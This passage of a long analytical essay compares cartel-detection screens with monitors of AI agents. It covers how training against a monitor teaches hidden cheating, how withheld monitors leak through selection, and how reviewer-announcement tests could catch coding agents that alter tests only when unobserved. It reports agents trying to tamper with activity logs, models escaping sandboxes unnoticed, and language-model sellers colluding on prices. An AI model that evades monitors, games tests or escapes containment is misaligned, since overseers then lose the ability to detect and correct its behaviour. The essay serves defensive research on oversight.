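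Wang and colleagues call both of the abilities they studied imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test. A model that can shape its reasoning may not tend to do so. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken monitoring of the company's internal work, but that their reasoning in those cases remained transparent. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

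Monitors that see only an agent's actions are also becoming less effective. UK AISI told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of the total. The newest model that UK AISI tested escaped without triggering an alert in 32 percent of its attempts, more than twice the rate of the earlier models. Monitors caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

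UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Detection pressure also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, because it can only reinforce concealment that a model is able to produce. If a model has to write out its plan to cheat, the monitor will catch most of its cheating, and training against the monitor will have little hidden cheating to reward. Once the model can carry out the same plan without writing it down, the same training can teach it to leave the plan unwritten.

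## Where the comparison between cartels and AI agents holds and fails

Anyone who applies the record of cartel screens to monitors of AI agents is arguing by analogy. The argument rests on five claims about the party under test:

1. It learns what the test measures.
2. It has to give something up to pass.
3. It needs partners, who leave traces when they coordinate and can inform on one another.
4. Theory describes how an honest party in its place would behave.
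5. Penalties deter it.

The first claim explains why a test stops working. The other four explain why cartel screens often keep some of their value anyway. A developer who can't count on those four therefore has less protection than a competition authority.

### Learning what the test measures

Cartels learn about screens from court judgments, published guidelines and, in the Japanese experiment, a letter. They learn slowly because someone in the ring has to understand the screen, work out which bids would pass and persuade the other members to submit them.

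A model trained on a monitor's verdicts can learn to evade the monitor without understanding how it works. Suppose that, of every 1,000 times the model cheats, it cheats openly 999 times and hides the cheating once. The monitor passes 10 percent of the open cheating and 90 percent of the hidden cheating, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind by its chance of passing. The ratio of hidden to open cheating then grows ninefold every round, and after four rounds hidden cheating makes up 87 percent of the remaining cheating. Real training changes a model more gradually, but it can run for hundreds of rounds. A cartel would have to survive four investigations to get even four rounds of feedback.

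A developer can cut off this feedback by withholding the monitor from training and selection. The model can still learn from documents, which puts it in roughly the position of a cartel, since a competition authority can't stop contractors from reading court judgments. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) suggests that a model might pick up collusive pricing from antitrust cases and academic papers, including that paper itself. It offers this only as a possibility, since nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular documents.

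### The cost of passing

A cartel exists to overcharge, so it can't pass a test that measures the overcharge unless it stops overcharging. But competition authorities rarely know firms' costs well enough to run such a test.

Agents can misbehave in many ways that can't be measured on a single scale. An agent might rewrite a failing test, copy a password or leave a security hole, and what it must give up to avoid detection is different for each. Leaving a plan out of its written reasoning hinders the agent only if it has to write the plan down to carry it out. Otherwise it loses nothing, just as a bidding ring loses nothing by changing the amount of a losing bid.

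The closest equivalent of a price test is a check on the result the user wanted. Suppose an agent has to write a program that converts dates, and it can see 20 tests. It could pass them all by storing the 20 expected answers in the program. If the developer then runs 200 tests that the agent has never seen, the agent can pass only by writing a program that works. It has to give up the cheating itself, as a ring does when it cuts its price. But a program with a secret back door can also convert every date correctly, so the extra tests don't stop a saboteur.

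### Partners who can confess

Many of a cartel's weaknesses come from having members. The Ticino ring met every week and wrote down its rules, the Kumatori ring depended on an intermediary, and any member of a ring can confess to save itself. A single model has no partners to meet with or discipline, and none who might confess. This is the most serious failure of the analogy, because confessions are the leading source of usable evidence against American cartels.

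An agent on a long task does have to coordinate with itself. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the model had no memory between decisions, so it wrote down plans and insights for the next one. An agent pursuing a scheme over many steps may have to rely on similar notes, which a monitor can read.

Agents that work in teams are more like a cartel than agents that work alone. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* ("Tested AI agents' 'ability to cooperate'"), reports that an Anthropic experiment with several agents led to price coordination and sabotage. A developer could try to reproduce leniency by rewarding an agent that reports another. But leniency relies on members having separate interests, which copies of one model may lack. If one copy is unwilling to report, the others probably are too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, found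 that two deployments of the same model bid slightly alike without communicating. An audit of one agent at a time can miss this similarity. An informant built on another company's model might be more like a rival firm.

### Knowing what honest work looks like

An economist can work out what an honest bidder would do from the profit the bidder expects at each price. Ortner and colleagues used this to prove that a competing firm would pass their tests, even in markets they had not studied.

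No similar theory describes how an honest agent would tidy up a large program. It might delete 400 lines or add 50, and either could be excellent work. A developer can compare the agent with people or with other models, but unusual work isn't necessarily dishonest. The developer can also measure how often a monitor flags honest work on tasks already tested, but without a theory there is no guarantee that the rate will hold for the next kind of task.

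### Fines and training penalties

A fine works by deterrence, so a firm that fears one may never collude, and the authority then never has to impose it. Paying a fine does not change a firm's owners or its desire for profit. A training penalty, by contrast, changes the agent itself, making the penalised behaviour less likely even if the agent could not foresee the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into negative rewards for agents that learn, and into rejected outputs or restricted access for language models.

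Suppose a firm could rig bids in two ways and doesn't know which one the authority can detect. A large enough fine will deter it from both. But a developer who trains an AI agent on a monitor's verdicts penalises only the kind of cheating that the monitor detects, and making the penalty ten times larger does nothing about the other kind.

Like firms, language models can also respond to penalties while they work. *Institutional AI* (2026) placed language-model sellers in a simulated market and graded each run by how severe the collusion was. The median grade was 3.5 without any rules, 3.0 when the sellers had only written principles in their prompts, and 2.0 when an enforcement system could warn, fine and suspend them. The written principles made the average grade worse for one model, GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced collusion more than written principles did, but it did not fully deter the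 sellers, who drew 427 fines in 90 runs.

Chassang and Ortner cite evidence that people respond better to small, frequent penalties than to large, rare ones, and they expect quick feedback to help artificial decision-makers learn too. Frequent feedback works well when an agent can pass a test only by behaving well. If the agent can also pass by hiding what it does, frequent feedback will teach it to hide sooner.

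### Reruns, inspection and retraining

A developer can rerun an AI agent's decision with different written plans, but a competition authority can't rerun a cartel's decision with different meeting minutes. Fish and colleagues reset their pricing agents to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, in a market where the competitive price was 1.47. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. These changes are small, but they show that the written plans influence the price.

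A developer can also examine a model's internal workings and retrain it after finding a fault. A competition authority usually has to raid a firm to see its documents, and it can't directly change how the firm behaves.

Testing an agent in advance is less conclusive. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that an examiner can try only a tiny fraction of the situations pricing software will meet. The software's makers could also hide collusion in situations the examiner won't try, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pollute less during emissions tests. If the software is a neural network, reading its code reveals little about how it will behave. A language model that recognises tests could likewise behave better during them, without anyone having planned it. Reruns are therefore better for explaining misbehaviour that a developer has already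 found than for showing that there is none.

### Language models that set prices

An AI agent that sets prices can do what a cartel does, so pricing software falls under both cartel detection and AI monitoring. In late November 2026, Singapore's competition authority warned that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026).

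Fish and colleagues had already observed high prices in experiments. They had two language-model agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. They instructed each agent mainly to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested collusion. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Both firms would have charged 1.47 if each had set its most profitable price given the other's, while a monopolist that owned both would have charged 1.92.

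In the original experiments, GPT-4 agents consistently priced above the competitive level of 1.47 and sometimes above the monopoly level. They charged less, though still more than 1.47, when their instructions mentioned that a firm usually sells more by pricing below its rival. In February 2026, the economists repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

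It is less clear that threats kept the prices up. The agents wrote about avoiding price wars and tended to follow each other's price changes. But even with the instructions that led to higher prices, a cut of 0.10 by one agent predicted a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period, which is a mild punishment. Some of the agents may instead have failed to maximise their own profit. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given one set of instructions with an agent given the other, the agent that charged less earned more.

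In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues found that people can drift towards high prices in a similar way. Participants designed pricing rules that competed in an experimental market. The economists added features common in commercial pricing tools, such as warnings about price wars and advice from a language model, and most of these raised prices.

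American law has trouble with such cases because the firms may not have agreed on anything. A shopkeeper could even ask the model whether it would collude and get a sincere-sounding no, as Fish and colleagues did when they asked ChatGPT. They quote a Department of Justice official who warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a poor compliance programme does not by itself prove an agreement.

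Rivals that share one program are easier to pursue. On July 29, 2026, a US appeals court found it plausible that casino hotels in Atlantic City had broken antitrust law by using the same pricing software, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* ("AI algorithmic pricing may involve monopoly"). Guests allege that the hotels gave the software confidential data and followed its recommendations about 90 percent of the time. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true. Unlike the experiments, this case involves several parties and a common supplier whose records a plaintiff can demand.

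Reading an agent's reasoning cannot reliably replace such records. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran nine language models in a similar market and compared the influences each model described with those a statistical analysis found in its prices. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched the analysis perfectly, yet its prices were above the competitive level. An agent's accurate statement that it is watching its rivals is weak evidence of collusion, because honest sellers watch their rivals too. The paper's subtitle claims that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, which seems too strong because the most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, and a monitor could have flagged that.

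### Auditing prices by their regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to judge a pricing algorithm by its sales data instead. They treat a seller as competing if it comes close to making the most profit it can, given what its rivals are doing. The measure is regret:

regret = average profit with the best replacement prices − average profit earned

A replacement is a rule such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60 instead", and it can set a different new price for each price the seller used. A competing seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns about the market.

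In their example, each sale costs the first seller 0.1 and the second seller 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one that offers the better deal, if either is worth its price. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding ones might charge 0.60 and 0.66. The table shows the first seller's regret and adds an invented case in which it charges an unusually low price.

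| First seller's conduct | Its price | Rival's price | Profit per buyer | Best price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competes | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Colludes | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.171 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Sells cheaply | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.120 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

The colluding seller earns more than the competing one, but it could earn still more by undercutting its partner. The audit looks for sellers that consistently pass up this extra profit.

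A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass this audit. Suppose the first seller can tell which buyers value both products at less than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and matches its rival's price of 0.66 for everyone else. It passes because no single price would earn it more, even though it would earn more by charging 0.60 to the buyers who now pay 0.66. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also finds that algorithms can meet the simpler standard while keeping prices high. The common algorithms simulated in the paper did reach competitive prices, so the standard allows high prices, but not every algorithm that meets it will produce them.

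The auditor has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The 2024 audit therefore requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the available data, so the seller has to show that it competed.

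Both audits need a lot of data. In the example, the colluding seller's regret is about 4 percent of its profit. An auditor would need about 10,000 buyers at each price, 0.60 and 0.52, for the difference in profit to be twice its standard error. Hartline and colleagues think the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

The audit also has the weakness that a rescaling ring exploits. A price of 0.60 would be best for an honest seller with a cost of 0.26, and 0.66 would be best for a rival with a cost of 0.38, so an auditor who thinks such costs possible has to pass both colluders. The 2025 paper found this problem in simulations of Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithms used the sellers' true costs and reached high prices, but they passed, without any plan to deceive, when the auditor allowed a wide enough range of costs. *The Economics of No-regret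 Learning Algorithms* (2026) also notes these false negatives.

Software offers a partial remedy, because a firm often has to enter its costs into a pricing program. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring outside suppliers of these programs to record those costs. A ring of builders leaves no such record of what it expected a road to cost.

Chassang and Ortner would build the same standard into the software. A firm would put its pricing AI inside a "wrapper", a second program that follows the AI's recommendations unless other prices would have earned more. The regulator wouldn't have to understand the AI. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner leave open how long that would take in a realistic market. The wrapper also counts only immediate profit, so it could stop an honest firm from charging less now to win customers who would be profitable later.

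### Whether the regret audit is safe

The regret audit is close to a safe test for sellers that want to maximise profit and know how to do it. Some algorithms drive regret towards zero whatever rivals do, so a member that leaves a cartel can always pass the audit by using one, and the cartel can't use the audit to threaten that member.

However, honest sellers that don't maximise profit can fail the test. In the table, the cheap seller gives buyers a bargain, yet its regret is more than six times the colluder's, and no positive cost would explain its price. Hartline and colleagues reply that firms use pricing software to make money and can easily obtain software that does it well. This is a reasonable defence of a legal requirement, but a failure then shows only that the seller priced badly, which a language model could do without colluding.

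A seller can also pass the audit while its customers overpay. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which one seller uses an algorithm with vanishing regret. The other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and ignores the first, so it can't be threatening anyone. Both can end up with a large share of the monopoly revenue. The 2025 paper answers that the second seller would fail the audit, and that prices can't stay high if both pass. That is correct, but if an authority can't audit the second seller, prices can stay high even though every seller it does audit passes.

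Some lawmakers would instead require pricing algorithms to act independently. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such rules conflict with competition. They prove that in some games, algorithms that learn well must generate information valuable to one another, even if each observes only its own payoffs. A test for conditional independence that correctly clears builders who prepare their bids separately could therefore wrongly flag honest algorithms that learn in the same market. The proof constructs particular games, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary markets.

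The regret audit is promising for AI because an agent trained on it would learn to undercut its rivals whenever that is profitable, which is the conduct the auditor wants. The agent's main way to pass without competing is to price like a firm with higher costs, and an auditor who knows the costs can rule that out. By contrast, an agent trained against a monitor of its reasoning can often pass just by writing less.

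### What a safe test for a coding agent would need

An agent that writes code has no profit to maximise, so regret has no obvious counterpart. A developer would first need a rule narrow enough to state exactly, such as "change a failing test only if the test is wrong", and then a list of the environments in which an honest agent must pass, including old projects full of outdated tests. An honest agent would change many tests in such a project, so a monitor that counted changes could fail it and would not be safe.

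One possible design is to run every task twice. The two versions are identical, except that the instructions in one say a reviewer will check any changes to the tests. A reviewer doesn't make a test right or wrong, so an honest agent should change tests equally often in both versions. The figures below are invented.

| Agent | Runs with a changed test, reviewer announced | Runs with a changed test, no reviewer | Result |
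|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, well-kept project | 1% | 1% | Passes |
| Honest, outdated tests | 12% | 12% | Passes |
| Cheats when it expects no check | 2% | 10% | Fails |
| Cheats regardless | 10% | 10% | Passes |

With 400 runs of each version, the third agent's 8-point difference is almost five times its standard error. Copies of an agent are cheap to run, so a developer can collect this much data far more easily than an authority can collect tenders.

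The design is safe only if honest agents ignore the announcement. A cautious honest agent might leave a wrong test alone to avoid an argument with the reviewer. The developer would have to allow for a small difference, as Ortner and colleagues allow for some narrow losses.

The agent that cheats regardless passes the screen for the same reason as a bidding ring that rescales all its bids. To catch the ring, an authority needs to know the firms' true costs. A developer can get equivalent knowledge by writing tasks in which every test is correct, so any change to a test breaks the rule. These tasks would have to look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognised them as artificial could behave well in them and cheat elsewhere.

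These tasks matter even more if the developer trains the agent on the results. An agent rewarded only for acting the same way in both versions could learn to cheat equally often in each. The developer would also have to penalise changes to tests it knows are correct.

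## Whether keeping the screen secret helps

A party that doesn't know how it will be tested can't easily prepare for the test. The OECD's 2013 paper therefore lists keeping a screen's design secret as one possible response to evasion, though one expected to defeat only some cartels.

| What it hides | What it may gain | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| That it screens at all | Cartels take no precautions | Investigations that follow no complaint |
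| The statistic | A ring may disguise the wrong feature of its bids | Court decisions and published research |
| The threshold | A ring can't stop just short of it | The pattern of which tenders the authority investigates |
| The data it is collecting | Firms don't destroy evidence | Requests to firms for information |

An authority that hides its screening entirely loses the deterrent effect, because a cartel that thinks nobody is looking has no reason to stop or confess. Authorities can instead announce that they screen but keep the details secret. According to the OECD, those that admit to screening rarely reveal its scope, frequency, methods or success rate. The announcement may still deter cartels in general, but it can't steer firms away from particular conduct if they don't know the rule against it.

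### What a hidden threshold can do

Suppose an authority investigates any price rise of more than 5 percent that costs don't explain. A cartel that knows this raises its price by just under 5 percent. A cartel that doesn't know might think any threshold between 0 and 10 percent equally likely. If the authority catches it, it loses the overcharge and pays a fine equal to the profit from a 5 percent rise. Its expected profit from a rise of r percent is:

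r × (1 − r ÷ 10) − 5 × r ÷ 10

This is highest when r is 2.5, so the secret halves the overcharge even though the authority never catches the cartel.

Hiding the cut-off for the coefficient of variation achieves much less. A ring can learn from published bids what honest tenders look like, then spread out its losing bids until the coefficient reaches the honest level of 8 percent, without knowing that the cut-off is 6 percent. It loses nothing by overshooting the cut-off.

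Hiding which statistic the screen uses is more useful, because a ring that guards against a variance screen may overcorrect and fail a test for missing bids. But a ring that rescales honest bids still passes both tests.

### How the secret gets out

The Swiss economists who found the See-Gaster cartel published both of their cut-offs in 2017, a year after the Commission sanctioned the firms. Publication let other authorities copy the method and critics test it, but it also let any road builder read the cut-offs.

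Collecting data can alert a cartel before a case begins. The OECD's 2013 paper reports that most authorities that screen try to avoid this by using public sources where they can. It warns that such data are often too aggregated to reveal a cartel (a yearly average hides daily price movements) and that colluding firms may publish misleading figures.

Accused firms also have a claim to see the method. According to the OECD's 2022 paper, authorities should disclose their econometric methods and assumptions to the parties. Disclosure also protects the authority from its own mistakes. For instance, two bidders may look like colluders because one company owns both, and they could quickly point that out if they knew what the screen had found. An authority that uses a screen only to decide where to look, and then proves its case with documents and witnesses, can keep more of the method secret.

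People can also work out a secret rule from its results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit scores to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company.

### When to announce the test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to explain when an examiner should announce what a test will cover. In its invented example, the police can patrol 20 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains 10 from each mile of speeding.

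| Fine | If the patrols are secret | If the police announce them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The expected fine is 8 per mile, so the driver speeds everywhere | The driver slows down on 20 miles |
| 60 | The expected fine is 12 per mile, so the driver slows down everywhere | The driver slows down on 20 miles |

Keeping the locations of speed traps secret spreads the expected penalty for speeding over the whole road, so it deters drivers only if the penalty at each point is still large enough. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test requires, because otherwise they might not study at all.

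Lazear's case for announcing applies to tests that a cartel can pass only by charging less, such as a comparison with known costs, just as a driver can pass an announced patrol only by slowing down. It does not extend to tests of how the losing bids are arranged, because a cartel can pass those without lowering its prices. The Japanese firms that learned how a screen worked passed it by changing their losing bids while prices stayed the same.

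### Uncertainty as an incentive

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and the employer can't tell which kind it has hired. The employer wants effort on both tasks and pays a fixed rate per unit of measured performance on each. If the worker knows the rates in advance, neither a single set of rates nor a choice between sets will get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

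The employer can do better by leaving the worker unsure which task will pay more. Suppose one formula pays 3 per unit of effort on the first task and 1 on the second, the other does the reverse, and a coin toss decides between them. A worker who puts 10 units into the first task earns either 30 or 10, an average of 20, while one who puts 5 into each earns 20 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore divide the effort.

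Such a worker also wants higher pay for bearing any risk that remains. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent formula does better than the opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge or barely minds risk, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. The opaque formula does better if, for instance, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

A manager who could go to prison for bid rigging presumably dislikes risk, which favours opacity. But a ring that copies honest bids doesn't have to divide its effort between two screens, because the same bids pass both. The worker in the model also knows both formulas but not which one will apply, so the model's scheme doesn't depend on keeping the formulas secret.

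### What repeated tests teach

Okat (2016), in *Deterring fraud by looking away*, argues that people who face the same audit method many times may learn its weaknesses. An auditor can slow this learning by varying the method. In the extreme case, the auditor does better by not auditing at all, even when audits cost nothing. For example, if a ring can beat a screen after seeing it used three times, an authority that uses it on three small repair jobs can't rely on it when a motorway contract comes up.

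A field trial in Chile supports the idea that audits can teach people how to evade them. In *Slippery Fish* (2021), researchers audited vendors selling fish illegally and sent mystery shoppers to track them every day. Audits worked less well when they were more frequent because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes.

A screen has an advantage over those audits because an authority can run it on old bids without the bidders noticing. Bidders learn something only when the authority acts on a flag. Okat's argument is therefore a reason to open cases selectively, but not to run the screen less often.

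People can also learn about a secret screen from not being caught. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) models a manager who doesn't know how good the monitor is and thinks less of it after each undetected fraud. Suppose the manager starts by thinking it equally likely that the monitor catches 40 percent of frauds or 5 percent. The manager then expects a 22.5 percent chance of being caught. After five undetected frauds, that estimate falls to about 8 percent, and the manager may try something larger. The paper offers this as an explanation for the relatively high number of extreme frauds in data on misstated accounts. If an authority hides both its method and its successes, people who haven't been caught may likewise infer that its screen is weak.

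### When a hidden rule hurts its owner

Ghalme and colleagues show how secrecy can make a classifier, a rule that sorts people into groups, less accurate. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true credit score of at least 600, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 50 points. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 650, everyone with a true score of 600 or above can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

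Now suppose the bank hides its bar of 650 and applicants guess that it is 640. Those between 600 and 640 inflate their scores to 640, and those between 640 and 650 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank rejects all of them, so it loses every good applicant between 600 and 650 because the guess was off by 10 points.

Ghalme and colleagues call the difference the price of opacity:

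price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" estimated how much accuracy a bank loses by keeping its lending rule secret, by simulating applicants' responses with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. The loss was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions and about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Secrecy can also improve accuracy, because a wrong guess about the rule sometimes stops an unqualified applicant from gaming it. The bank in this model designs its rule as if applicants knew it, but a bank that could predict their guesses could allow for them.

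Frequent rule changes don't necessarily help. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past rules. It constructs cases in which hiding the current rule multiplies the owner's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. With γ = 0.9, that is a factor of 10. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) suggests that the owner reveal partial information about the rule, enough for qualified people to pass but not enough for unqualified people.

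In the bank example, the harm comes from a rule that good applicants can pass only by inflating their scores. An honest firm passes a safe test by bidding as it normally would, so it loses nothing if the authority hides the test. Secrecy is riskier with an unsafe one, because honest firms that fear being flagged may change their bids in ways the authority can't predict.

### Confidential audit scores

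The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has long used a partly secret screen. The IRS document *Discriminant Function (DIF)* explains that a computer assigns weights to certain features of each tax return and adds them up to get a score. The agency then ranks returns by score and makes the highest-scoring ones available for audit. The public knows that the score exists and roughly how it works, but not the weights.

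The U.S. Code lets the IRS withhold its standards for choosing which returns to audit if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The IRS (2019) counts an individual's score among those standards. In *Wilder v. Commissioner* (1985), the agency argued that taxpayers who saw their scores might figure out the system and get around it.

Simple algebra supports that argument. If a score were the weighted sum of 30 numbers on a return, 30 sufficiently different returns and their scores would be enough to find every weight. An audit reveals much less, because it shows only that the agency chose the return, possibly for a reason other than its score. DIF accounted for about 25,800 of the 102,300 audits of individual returns that revenue agents closed in fiscal year 2016, according to *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic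 Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

The formula has therefore probably been easier to keep secret than a cartel screen, though we can't tell from that how much tax evasion the secrecy prevents. Secrecy also makes a poor scoring formula hard to challenge. TIGTA found that, for most classes of return, the highest-scoring returns that revenue agents audited often did not yield more tax than lower-scoring ones. The IRS replied that these results held no useful lesson for its current models, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without the formula.

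Secrecy can also hide unfairness. According to FedScoop, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed IRS research that found racial disparities in audits, with outdated models as one possible cause. Inspectors with access to the confidential material can partly replace public scrutiny, but they have more and more to inspect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS, 65 of which were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

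The IRS also checks the score by auditing a random sample of returns, and it uses the results to update the formula. An authority that investigates only the tenders flagged by its secret screen has no such check, and may not notice when cartels have learned to pass it.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

Keeping a monitor secret from an AI agent requires controlling where the monitor's verdicts go. Not mentioning the monitor in the agent's instructions may be worthwhile, since OpenAI's agents wrote less reasoning once they knew about one. But if the verdicts are used in training, the model can still adapt to them without being told about the monitor.

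*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) concludes that a developer who trains a model against a monitor needs a separate check on behaviour, because the monitor may be of little use after that training. In one set of runs, the monitor was a probe, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. Its score fell to the lowest possible level while every run was still exploiting a flaw in the task. Models trained against a different monitor, which scored the opening of their output, could pass it with generic planning text and then cheat.

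Training against a monitor can still be worthwhile, but weak penalties aren't a safe compromise. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared penalties of different strengths for cheating on a task. When the penalties were light and infrequent, the models learned to cheat despite being penalized. Stronger penalties can suppress cheating, but if they dominate the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor.

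A developer can use one monitor for training and withhold another. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used one judge to supply part of the reward and three other monitors to evaluate the finished model. The researchers used reward on held-out data to choose which saved version to evaluate, so the three monitors did not affect that choice.

The withheld monitor must also make different mistakes from the one used in training. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 percent of cheating, and training against the first leaves only the cheating it misses. The second still catches 80 percent of what remains if their mistakes are independent, but none of it if they miss exactly the same cases. Two copies of one language model with different prompts could miss nearly the same cases.

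Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise recommends that monitoring should ideally be decorrelated from the techniques used in training, because the monitor's main purpose is to catch the failures that training did not remove.

### How a withheld monitor leaks

A developer who trains 64 versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags has let the monitor influence the result. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and choosing among 64 versions conveys at most 6 bits of information, because 2⁶ = 64. A training run that marks each of 100,000 attempts as a pass or a fail can convey up to 100,000 bits.

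The six bits from choosing one of 64 versions can do only limited damage. If the versions come from independent training runs, the choice can make any particular kind of version at most 64 times as likely. So if one version in 10,000 hides its misbehaviour well, the chance of picking one is at most 0.64 percent. But if the developer makes ten such choices, each time training 64 new versions from the one chosen before, the choices can carry 60 bits, which is enough to single out one possibility in a billion billion.

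Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with test sets, the questions they withhold from training to measure what a model has learned. Suppose 64 models guess at random on 1,000 true-or-false questions. Each should get about 50 percent right, but the best will typically get nearly 54 percent by luck. On a fresh set of questions, that model should get only about 50 percent. Fresh tasks can likewise reveal that a model drew few flags by luck. But a model that drew few flags because it hides misbehaviour well will also hide it on the new tasks, so the developer needs a different monitor to catch it.

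Selection still has an advantage over training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two ways to find a French speaker. One is to ask for a translation, which finds someone who speaks French. The other is to advertise a million pounds for saying a sentence in French, and the first passer-by looks up the words. Training resembles the advertisement because it lets the model learn the right answer without having the quality being tested for.

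How much selection helps depends on how many models in the pool are aligned. The same post considers an objection in which only 1 percent of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass. A model that passes then has only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned, so a developer who kept it for passing would still almost certainly have a misaligned one.

Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that using monitoring flags to choose among saved versions of an agent could select one that hides its behaviour better. It says the effect will probably be minor in practice and smaller than the safety benefit. The arithmetic supports this for an occasional choice among a few versions, but not for a long series of choices. The paper also proposes using failures found by monitoring to improve the judges used in training. That may make the agent better, but it also brings information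 about what the monitor detects into training, so the developer will eventually need a new monitor to check the result.

Withholding every good monitor from training would be wasteful, because training might fix some of the faults they find. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can still measure alignment. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* weighs the benefit of training on a monitor against the risk of selecting for better concealment. A sensible division is to train on checks that an agent can pass only by doing the work properly, such as unseen tests of a program, and to withhold monitors of its reasoning.

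### How long a secret lasts

How long secrecy helps depends more on how much the tested party learns from each result than on how carefully anyone guards the secret. Most taxpayers learn at most once a year whether the IRS has chosen their return for audit. A bidding ring may see only a few cartel decisions in a decade, though one detailed decision can reveal the whole method. A model in training can receive thousands of results in a day.

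Secrecy gives a competition authority the most time to use a screen when a ring has to give up profit to guard against tests it can't identify, but almost no time when the ring copies honest bids in full. An authority with a new screen should therefore run it secretly on old tenders and open its first cases where the most money is at stake, since other rings may learn from those cases how to pass the screen.

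A developer can measure the loss more directly by recording every decision that a withheld monitor influenced. A single yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model passes on at most one bit of information. If the monitor blocks the release, the developer has to find and fix the cause instead of retraining the model until the flags stop.

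## Whether random screening helps

An authority can publish its tests and still be unpredictable. It can choose at random whom to check, so that nobody knows they are safe; when to check, so that nobody can plan around the date; or which test to use, so that preparing for one test is not enough. How much this helps depends on whether the checks still catch the cheats they are used on.

### Choosing whom to check

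Suppose a firm gains 10 by cheating on a contract, the penalty is 40, and a check catches half of the cheats. If the authority checks a share p of all contracts at random, a cheat expects to pay:

p × 0.5 × 40 = 20p

Cheating stops paying when this reaches 10, so the authority has to check half of all contracts. In general:

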